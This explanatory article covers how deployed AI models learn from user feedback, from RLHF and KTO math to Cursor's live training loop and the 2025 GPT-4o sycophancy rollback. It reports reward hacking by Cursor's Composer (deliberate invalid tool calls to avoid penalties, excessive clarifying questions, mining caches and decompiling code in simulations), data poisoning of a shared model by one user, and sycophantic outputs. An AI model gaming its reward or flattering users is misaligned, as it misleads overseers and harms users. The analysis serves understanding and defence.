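# Learning from billions of users: feedback loops, data poisoning and drift in continuously updated AI models

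## What does it mean for a deployed model to learn from its users?

Several companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants train later versions of their models on users' ratings and behaviour. This is usually called learning from users, but the phrase covers very different arrangements. A chatbot may remember that a user is vegetarian, which doesn't change the model itself. A developer may collect ratings for months and then train a new version of a chatbot on them, or release a new version of a code-completion tool every two hours, based on which suggestions programmers have just accepted. Both of these change the model for everyone who uses it.

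### Weights and checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that control how strongly each artificial neuron influences others. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. A developer can test a checkpoint, release it, or go back to it if a later one is worse.

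Training has two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Lambert divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning (which moves the model towards responses people like), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. User feedback belongs mostly to preference fine-tuning, whose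 best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Most developers then freeze the weights and release the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Praising a chatbot during a conversation therefore does not change its weights.

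### Memory, retraining and live updates

ChatGPT seems to know its regular users because the software gives the model notes about them, without changing its weights. OpenAI's help page says that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", which means that the software puts text about the user into the prompt, next to the user's question. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how a background process goes through a user's chat history and compiles these notes, which the user can read and correct. The latest version of this process began reaching paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, according to the technology site Thurrott.

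The difference matters most when something harmful has to be removed. Someone can delete a stored note or document, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that training has spread through the weights.

Periodic retraining changes the model's weights. The developer gathers feedback, trains a new checkpoint offline, tests it and replaces the deployed model with it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a 2022 study with a much shorter cycle, in which Anthropic retrained its models roughly weekly on fresh feedback and crowdworkers rated the results substantially higher.

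At the fast end, companies train models on live traffic throughout the day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, gets a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

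| System | What changes | How often | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Notes in the prompt | Continually, in the background | One user |
| GPT-4o, 2024–25 | Weights | Every two to three months | Everyone using the model |
| Anthropic's 2022 study | Weights | About weekly | Everyone using the model |
| Cursor Composer | Weights | As often as every five hours | Everyone using the model |
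| Cursor Tab | Weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Everyone using the model |

Online learning is repeated updating from data that arrives during use. Continual learning is the broader aim of adding knowledge over time without retraining from scratch and without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as new training overwrites them. Even Tab's loop produces separate checkpoints, each fixed while it serves users. The Oxford initiative's warning about continual learning concerns a model whose weights change as people accept, reject and correct its output, with no natural boundary between versions. On that view, Cursor is somewhere between ordinary retraining and fully continual learning, and the difference between "periodic" and "live" updating is a matter of degree.

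Updates differ in who receives them as well as in how often they happen. A shared update changes the weights that serve all users. A developer can instead leave the main model alone and train a small add-on for one customer, most often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Removing the add-on leaves the main model as it was. Transformer compares the add-on to a sticky note in a cookbook and says it needs about as much memory as a short phone video.

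### What counts as feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from the user's behaviour, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a question in irritation, or coming back the next day.

Explicit ratings are easy to interpret but scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to responses from Meta's chatbot. (They class the heart as an implicit signal, but it is explicit in the sense used here because users press it deliberately.) About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI, and users often gave them to say goodbye, so they are unrepresentative of the chatbot's overall use. They still carry some information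 about satisfaction. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, though this is a correlation and hearts may simply mark people who already liked the product.

Implicit feedback is far more plentiful. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject every suggestion it shows. To train on these responses, Cursor has to turn them into numbers. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A model that maximises this score will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least one in four. This rule follows from the three numbers rather than being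 programmed directly, and a different choice of numbers would have made the tool offer suggestions more or less often.

### From one thumbs-down to a changed weight

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a tax deadline, gets the wrong date and clicks thumbs-down. Published accounts from OpenAI and Meta suggest that the feedback then takes roughly the following route.

The click only creates a record. Each of Meta's records held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a 1 if the user then gave a heart or a 0 if not. A record of the tax complaint would look much the same, with a 0. The developer may then clean the data. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, filtered out personal details and took at most 200 prompts from any one user (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,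 2022). Meta filtered much less and kept even adversarial examples, relying on a separate safety score later in training.

Next, the record helps train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. Meta built its reward model from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, replacing the part that outputs text with one that outputs a score. Meta trained it on a million examples, raising the share of hearts to 10% so that there were enough of them to learn from. If the reward model had given the tax answer a 60% chance of approval, that prediction would be too high, since the record contains a 0. Training would then adjust the model's weights so that similar answers score a little lower.

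The record holds only a 0, so it is unclear what counts as similar. The user may have objected to the date, the brusque tone, or the length.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes new responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The batch need not include the tax question. The complaint's only remaining effect is a slight change in how the reward model scores responses in general, and that change can affect the chatbot's answers on other subjects, such as gardening.

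User approval is usually one score among several. In training, Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, both judged by models trained on expert annotators' choices, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts from users. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and agreement with its published rules of behaviour alongside whether users like the answer. The company tests the finished checkpoint and releases it if it passes, and only then can users see any effect of a thumbs-down.

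### The objective, term by term

The reinforcement-learning step maximises a quantity that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in essentially this form:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt and y is a response. The model in training is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference model π₀ is a fixed copy, normally of the model before this round of training. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score that the reward model gives to the trained model's own responses. Maximising this term alone favours whatever responses the reward model rates highest, including those that score well by accident.

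The other term penalizes the trained model for moving away from the reference. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses that the trained model writes. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. If β is 0.1, a response that is 100 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference loses 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 points of reward.

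The penalty is used because a reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. If training changes the chatbot enough, it will produce responses unlike any that a person rated, and the reward model's scores for them will mean little. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. But if training is repeated and each new checkpoint becomes the next reference, the penalty limits how much the model changes in each round, not how much it changes in total.

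### Learning without a reward model: DPO and KTO

RLHF is slow and can be unstable, and two popular shortcuts skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, works from pairs: for one prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It starts from a standard assumption about such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

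Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this means that a response's reward equals β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimise, that contains no reward model:

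L(DPO) = −E[log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])]

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. In experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

A thumbs-down doesn't come in a pair, however. The user saw one answer and disliked it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this case, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. Write s for log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], which measures how much likelier training has made the response. With the default settings the loss, averaged over all ratings, is:

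- for a thumbs-up, 1 − σ(β(s − z₀))
- for a thumbs-down, 1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference, which in practice the method estimates roughly from each batch. A thumbs-up pushes s above z₀, and a thumbs-down pushes it below. If training makes a liked response more likely through a crude change that also shifts everything else, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what was particular to that response. Ratings that the model already fits very well, or contradicts very strongly, have almost no effect. This limits the harm from mistaken clicks, but the model may also fail to learn from correct ratings that are hard to fit.

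On public research datasets, KTO matched or beat DPO with models of 1 to 30 billion weights. With one 7-billion-weight model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the positive examples. These experiments ran offline rather than in a live product, but they suggest that single clicks are usable training data. KTO would also act on the tax complaint more directly, making the answer the user disliked less likely without a reward model in between.

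### Fresh data and A/B tests

DPO and KTO can learn from old ratings, but Cursor's method for Tab needs on-policy data, meaning data that the current version of the model produced. The method directly estimates how a change in the weights would change the average reward, and this calculation is no longer valid when the samples come from an earlier version. After each update, Cursor therefore has to deploy the new checkpoint to users quickly and record how they respond to get fresh samples.

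Companies also use feedback to decide whether to release a checkpoint. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to different versions and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference can be attributed to the model. Han and colleagues tested their three versions this way, with at least a million prompts for each, and counted hearts. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in a small group of users. The same kind of click can therefore serve both as training data and as evidence that the training worked, so a fault in what the clicks measure would go undetected at both stages.

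### One person's rating, everyone's model

Personalisation in ordinary software affects only the person who caused it, as when someone teaches a phone keyboard a rude word and it turns up in their own messages. An update to a shared model can affect everyone, because there is one set of weights and every rating that survives the filters influences it. A single rating usually makes little difference among millions, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one user with no special access could change what a model would tell everyone else by writing prompts and rating the replies. The study used a simulated training pipeline and research models with 7 billion weights.

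## How does a live learning loop work, and who runs one?

The most detailed public account of a shared model learning from its users within hours is Cursor's March 2026 description of how it retrains Composer, the agent in its code editor. When a programmer asks for a change, Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where the agent works on a copy of a codebase and a program checks the result. Jackson and colleagues write that this has worked very well, but that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A second model can play the user, but then its errors become part of the training. Live traffic needs no simulated user because it comes from real people working on real code.

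### One cycle of the loop

A cycle starts with the checkpoint customers are using. Cursor's editor records how they respond to the model's output, and the company collects billions of tokens of these interactions. A data pipeline turns the behaviour into rewards, which Cursor uses to calculate an adjustment to all of the model's weights.

The Composer post doesn't name the algorithm for that calculation, but the company's earlier post on Tab, its code-completion model, does. Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which rests on this identity:

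∇J = E[R(s, a) · ∇log π(a|s)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's suggestion, R is the reward it earned, and π(a|s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Each update therefore makes a suggestion more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the reward. With Tab's simplified rewards (0.75 and −0.25), one acceptance has three times the effect of one rejection, in the opposite direction, so the effects cancel out at the threshold of one acceptance in four suggestions.

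Cursor wants fresh data because the formula averages over suggestions from the current model. Some reuse of older data seems harmless, and even useful. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a prototype that trains an add-on to a model with 8 billion weights while the model is in use. They varied how many updates each recorded conversation stayed available for. With one standard algorithm, results improved as they raised this limit from 1 to 25, but training became unstable at 50. Another algorithm remained stable at 50. The task was simulated, so the exact limits may not carry over to a product. Jackson and colleagues add that with stale data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

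Before release, Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live and the next cycle starts. The whole process takes about five hours. The reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch, and only a product with heavy traffic can fill one that quickly.

### What the A/B tests measured

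Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These results come from a live product, so they are more relevant than a benchmark score. They are also modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

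For Tab, Jackson and colleagues report that the retrained model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected. That was largely the aim, since unwanted suggestions distract programmers, but it differs from writing better code. Cursor trained Tab itself to withhold these suggestions, whereas GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had used a separate filter for the same purpose. The filter was a small statistical model that scored each suggestion using 11 features of the situation and hid any that scored below 15%.

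### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high reward without doing what the developer wanted the reward to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

One involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer began to make invalid calls, and so never received the negative reward for failing.

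A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose Composer succeeds at one kind of task one time in five, and that a success scores 1 and a failure −1. A genuine attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, something else must become more likely. Broken calls are a natural candidate, because they never reach the training data and so are never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. The post doesn't explain how the company found the problem.

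In the other, subtler case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, since it wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but did not publish the new formula.

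### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can contain a loophole. But it argues that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are less forgiving because they want to get something done. Each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report".

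Cursor's two cases only partly support this. Users were probably annoyed by broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected the training. Cursor found the clarifying questions through its monitoring. A programmer who gets a sensible-looking question can't tell that the agent now asks far more questions than it did last week. The hack might even have improved one of the A/B measures, because users will probably keep a larger share of an agent's edits if it makes only safe ones.

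Developers also sometimes catch models cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature missing from a codebase. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a cache left by a Python type checker. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor used AI monitoring agents to find and diagnose both cases.

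The argument works best for failures that users notice quickly, such as code that doesn't run. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is often too soon for anyone to discover a security hole or a design that will be hard to maintain. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model provided the reward captures what users want, which it didn't in either of their cases. A hack in a live product can also reach customers before anyone catches it, whereas a hack in a simulation wastes computing time.

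### Learning from the next message

Accepting a suggestion or keeping an edit in a code editor is a fairly clear signal, but in a conversation the user's reaction is usually somewhere in the next message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts this reaction for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. While the agent handles the new message, a separate judge model reads it for what it implies about the previous response.

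The judge produces a score and, where possible, a correction. It rates the response several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the system uses the majority rating as the score. A user reply such as "thanks, looks good" yields only a score. But if the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge can also turn the complaint into a correction, written as a short hint.

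The system adds the hint to the original prompt and runs the same model again on the response it already wrote. With the hint, the model assigns different probabilities to each token, and training moves the model towards those probabilities even without the hint. Comparing the two sets of probabilities shows which words should have been different, while a score shows only that the response was bad. Some hints change the probabilities so sharply that training becomes unstable, so the system limits how much any one token can contribute and favors hints that leave the model's most likely choices mostly unchanged. Cursor used a similar technique in training Composer 2.5. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, a hint listing the available tools produced the better probabilities for that one turn.

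Wang and colleagues tested their system on simulated users. A model with 32 billion weights played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all working on school mathematics problems with an agent of 4 billion weights. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, which the experiment defined by markers such as bold text and numbered lists. The assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". Nobody stated a preference in the opening message. The experiment counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row:

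| Method | One model shared by all three | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

For a single user, changing the weights was no faster than storing notes about that user. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0, which stores notes. Training was faster only when the three users shared a model. However, their preferences hardly conflicted, and a program could check each one by looking for a format, a length or a phrase.

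### How noisy are real users?

Real conversations are harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. In 109 conversations the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive.

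*WildReward* (2026) reports very different figures for WildChat. Of 10,000 follow-up messages, it classed about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The gap may come partly from which conversations each study sampled and partly from how each defined feedback. Liu and colleagues count rephrasing a request, or asking for missing information, as negative feedback. *WildReward* counts a message as neutral unless it explicitly expresses feedback. A developer has to choose a definition before training starts, and the choice changes the reward.

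Software then has to find the feedback. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, but the task isn't easy for people either, since the researchers' labels agreed substantially but not perfectly.

Even correctly identified praise can be misleading. In the LMSYS logs, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than random ones, and many came from users who praised the model to encourage it while trying to jailbreak it (get it to break its safety rules). *WildReward* found that users also complained after a model had correctly refused a request. Refusals can't explain most complaints, though, because Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before negative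 feedback as elsewhere.

More data reduces only some of these errors. If each rating equals the response's true quality plus a random error, the typical error in the average of n ratings is proportional to 1/√n, so an average of a million ratings is a thousand times as precise as a single rating. But if users consistently praise jailbroken answers, the average approaches the wrong value, and more ratings only bring it closer to that value.

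Liu and colleagues also trained models on the feedback using KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They tested the trained models on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the LMSYS feedback, and from 26.0 to 24.3 after training on the WildChat feedback. Mistral-7B's score barely changed with LMSYS (from −19.0 to −18.8) but rose to 11.7 with WildChat.

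The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the disliked answers, either using the user's complaint or from scratch, and trained the small models on the rewrites. Including the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and hurt in all four on WildBench. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

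These experiments show that a model can get worse when a developer simply rewards whatever users liked. They don't settle whether Cursor's loop works, because the responses in the logs came from other models, which made the feedback far from on-policy, and each run used thousands of conversations rather than billions of tokens.

### The case for learning from use

Developers want to learn from users despite the noise, partly because the data already exist. Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, a talk by Arjun Karanam of the startup Trajectory, describes the trillions of tokens that agents produce at work as a resource that companies now throw away. Annotators charge for every judgement and have to guess what someone else wanted, whereas a user who rejects an edit knows what they wanted. Nobody pays for each label from a user, but a company still has to build the pipeline and have the right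 to train on its customers' conversations.

Live use also covers situations that are expensive to recreate. Fallah and colleagues point out that realistic offline copies of complex environments can become too expensive to build, and that an agent usually can't reset the real world to try a second approach.

A model with fixed weights also goes out of date. It doesn't learn about a software library released after its training, and it can repeat the same mistake for months. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes companies that patch a prompt and close the complaint, only for the same kind of error to return, leaving a system that is often "no better on day 500 than it was on day one".

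Fallah and colleagues tested their prototype on a chatbot under attack. Another model tried to talk the chatbot into breaking the rules in its instructions, and adapted its attacks as the chatbot improved. Without training, the chatbot kept to its rules in 27% of cases. Putting earlier examples in its prompt gave 24%, while the best version of continual weight training reached 75%. This is good evidence that live updates can help when conditions keep changing. But the experiment used only 100 scenarios, and an automatic checker decided whether the chatbot had followed the rules, which is a much less noisy signal than a user's mood.

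### Who runs one in late 2026?

Cursor's Tab and Composer are the clearest examples of shared models that learned from live use within hours. Code suits the method because users react quickly and their reactions are tied to a result, whereas most replies in ordinary chat contain no explicit judgement. Others can also use the technique. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a toolkit that trains a code-completion model on users' acceptances and rejections, then runs an A/B test to check whether the acceptance rate has risen.

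No general-purpose chatbot appears to update its shared weights during use, although the evidence is indirect and varies by company. Transformer had reported by March 2026 that Claude's memory of a user is kept in a separate database and that frontier models' weights are frozen once deployed. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their models through named releases, according to Last Week in AI (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Meta's published work on "Love" reactions describes offline training. For Google's Gemini, the conclusion rests only on general descriptions of the industry.

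None of this is a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta that a live model stays fixed between announcements. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name. Still, chatbot companies have good reasons not to update a model after every piece of feedback. Transformer argues that bad actors could easily make such a model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

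SpaceX has bought Cursor since the company described its loop, completing the purchase on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had already released the first model it trained with Cursor, Grok 4.5, in July. By November, the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and no longer Composer. At the end of that month, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor had become Grok Build. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs, or whether SpaceXAI has applied it to Grok.

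## What does a model learn when user approval is the reward?

A thumbs-up in a chat is less closely tied to results than an accepted edit in a code editor. People give it moments after reading an answer, when they can tell whether it was clear and friendly but often not whether it was right. Someone who asks whether a contract is safe to sign may find out a year later, after the rating has gone into the training data.

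A model rewarded for user approval can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts confirming a mistaken calculation and accepting a flawed premise as sycophancy, as well as flattery.

### How an approval score can change the winner

Developers rarely train on approval alone. A simple way to combine it with other scores is to add them up:

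R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₐa(x, y)

R is the total reward for response y to prompt x. Each r scores one quality, such as correctness or safety, and a is the approval that a reward model predicts. The developer chooses the reward weights, w, which are separate from the weights inside the model.

Suppose a user wants to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks a chatbot what it thinks. One answer points out the risks and suggests looking at the accounts first. The other praises the user's loyalty and courage. The scores here are invented, and "primary reward" stands for everything except approval:

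| Answer | Primary reward | Predicted approval | Total without approval | Total with approval weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

Adding the approval term turns the candid answer's lead of 0.2 into a lead of 0.1 for the flattering answer. The flattering answer scores 0.6 higher on approval, and a third of that cancels its deficit of 0.2, so it ranks first once the weight on approval passes one third, even if the developer doesn't reduce the weight on the primary reward.

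### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

The reward determines how answers rank, but how often the model gives each one also depends on how strongly training optimises for reward. In the ideal case, RLHF scales each answer's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

Suppose the restaurant question has only these two answers and the reference model flatters 20% of the time. With β at 0.1, training without the approval term cuts this rate to 3%, while training with the term raises it to 40%. With the same reward as in the 40% case but β at 0.02, the model flatters 97% of the time.

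Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. When optimisation is weak, the change in how often a model agrees with a user's false belief is approximately

p(1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / β

where p is how often the reference model already agrees. In the restaurant example, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.1, or 16 percentage points, compared with an exact answer of about 20. If the reference model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, p(1 − p) is close to zero and weak optimisation changes little. The risk is greatest where the model wavers. Optimisation also has no built-in tendency towards flattery: if the reward favours corrections, the same process makes the model more truthful.

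To measure how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

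Those tests ran offline. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up.

Strong optimisation can also seek out answers that were too rare to matter before. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, here called A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B 49% of the time each and C only 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward partly measures something irrelevant and comes out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the reference model's ordinary output, a higher reward still goes with higher quality on average, so the reward looks sound. Applying the exp(R/β) rule to these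 numbers gives the following:

| Optimisation | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 5% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 23% |
| β = 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 69% |

The reward rises all the way down the table, while quality rises and then falls. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the standard experiment, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained against an imperfect reward model. Performance eventually fell when measured by a stronger reward model, which they treated as the truth.

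The fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimising a reward that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because the reward still ranks every answer correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of answer.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round brings a smaller gain. But new ratings can only correct the reward model's errors in predicting what users will approve of. If users approve of something that is bad for them, a more accurate reward model will still score it highly.

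### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o in which OpenAI combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model generally did well in offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their main concern was tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to release it because of the users' positive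 response.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realized that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

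OpenAI says that, besides complimenting users, the withdrawn version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, which it credits to Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user posing as someone with an eating disorder.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and so had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The thumbs signal is therefore a probable contributor, but OpenAI published no experiment that separates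 its effect from those of the other changes.

The restaurant example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could have this result. The candid answer starts 0.2 ahead. If three changes each add 0.08 to the flattering answer's score, any one of them tested alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but together they add 0.24 and put the flattering answer first. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had just become a reward.

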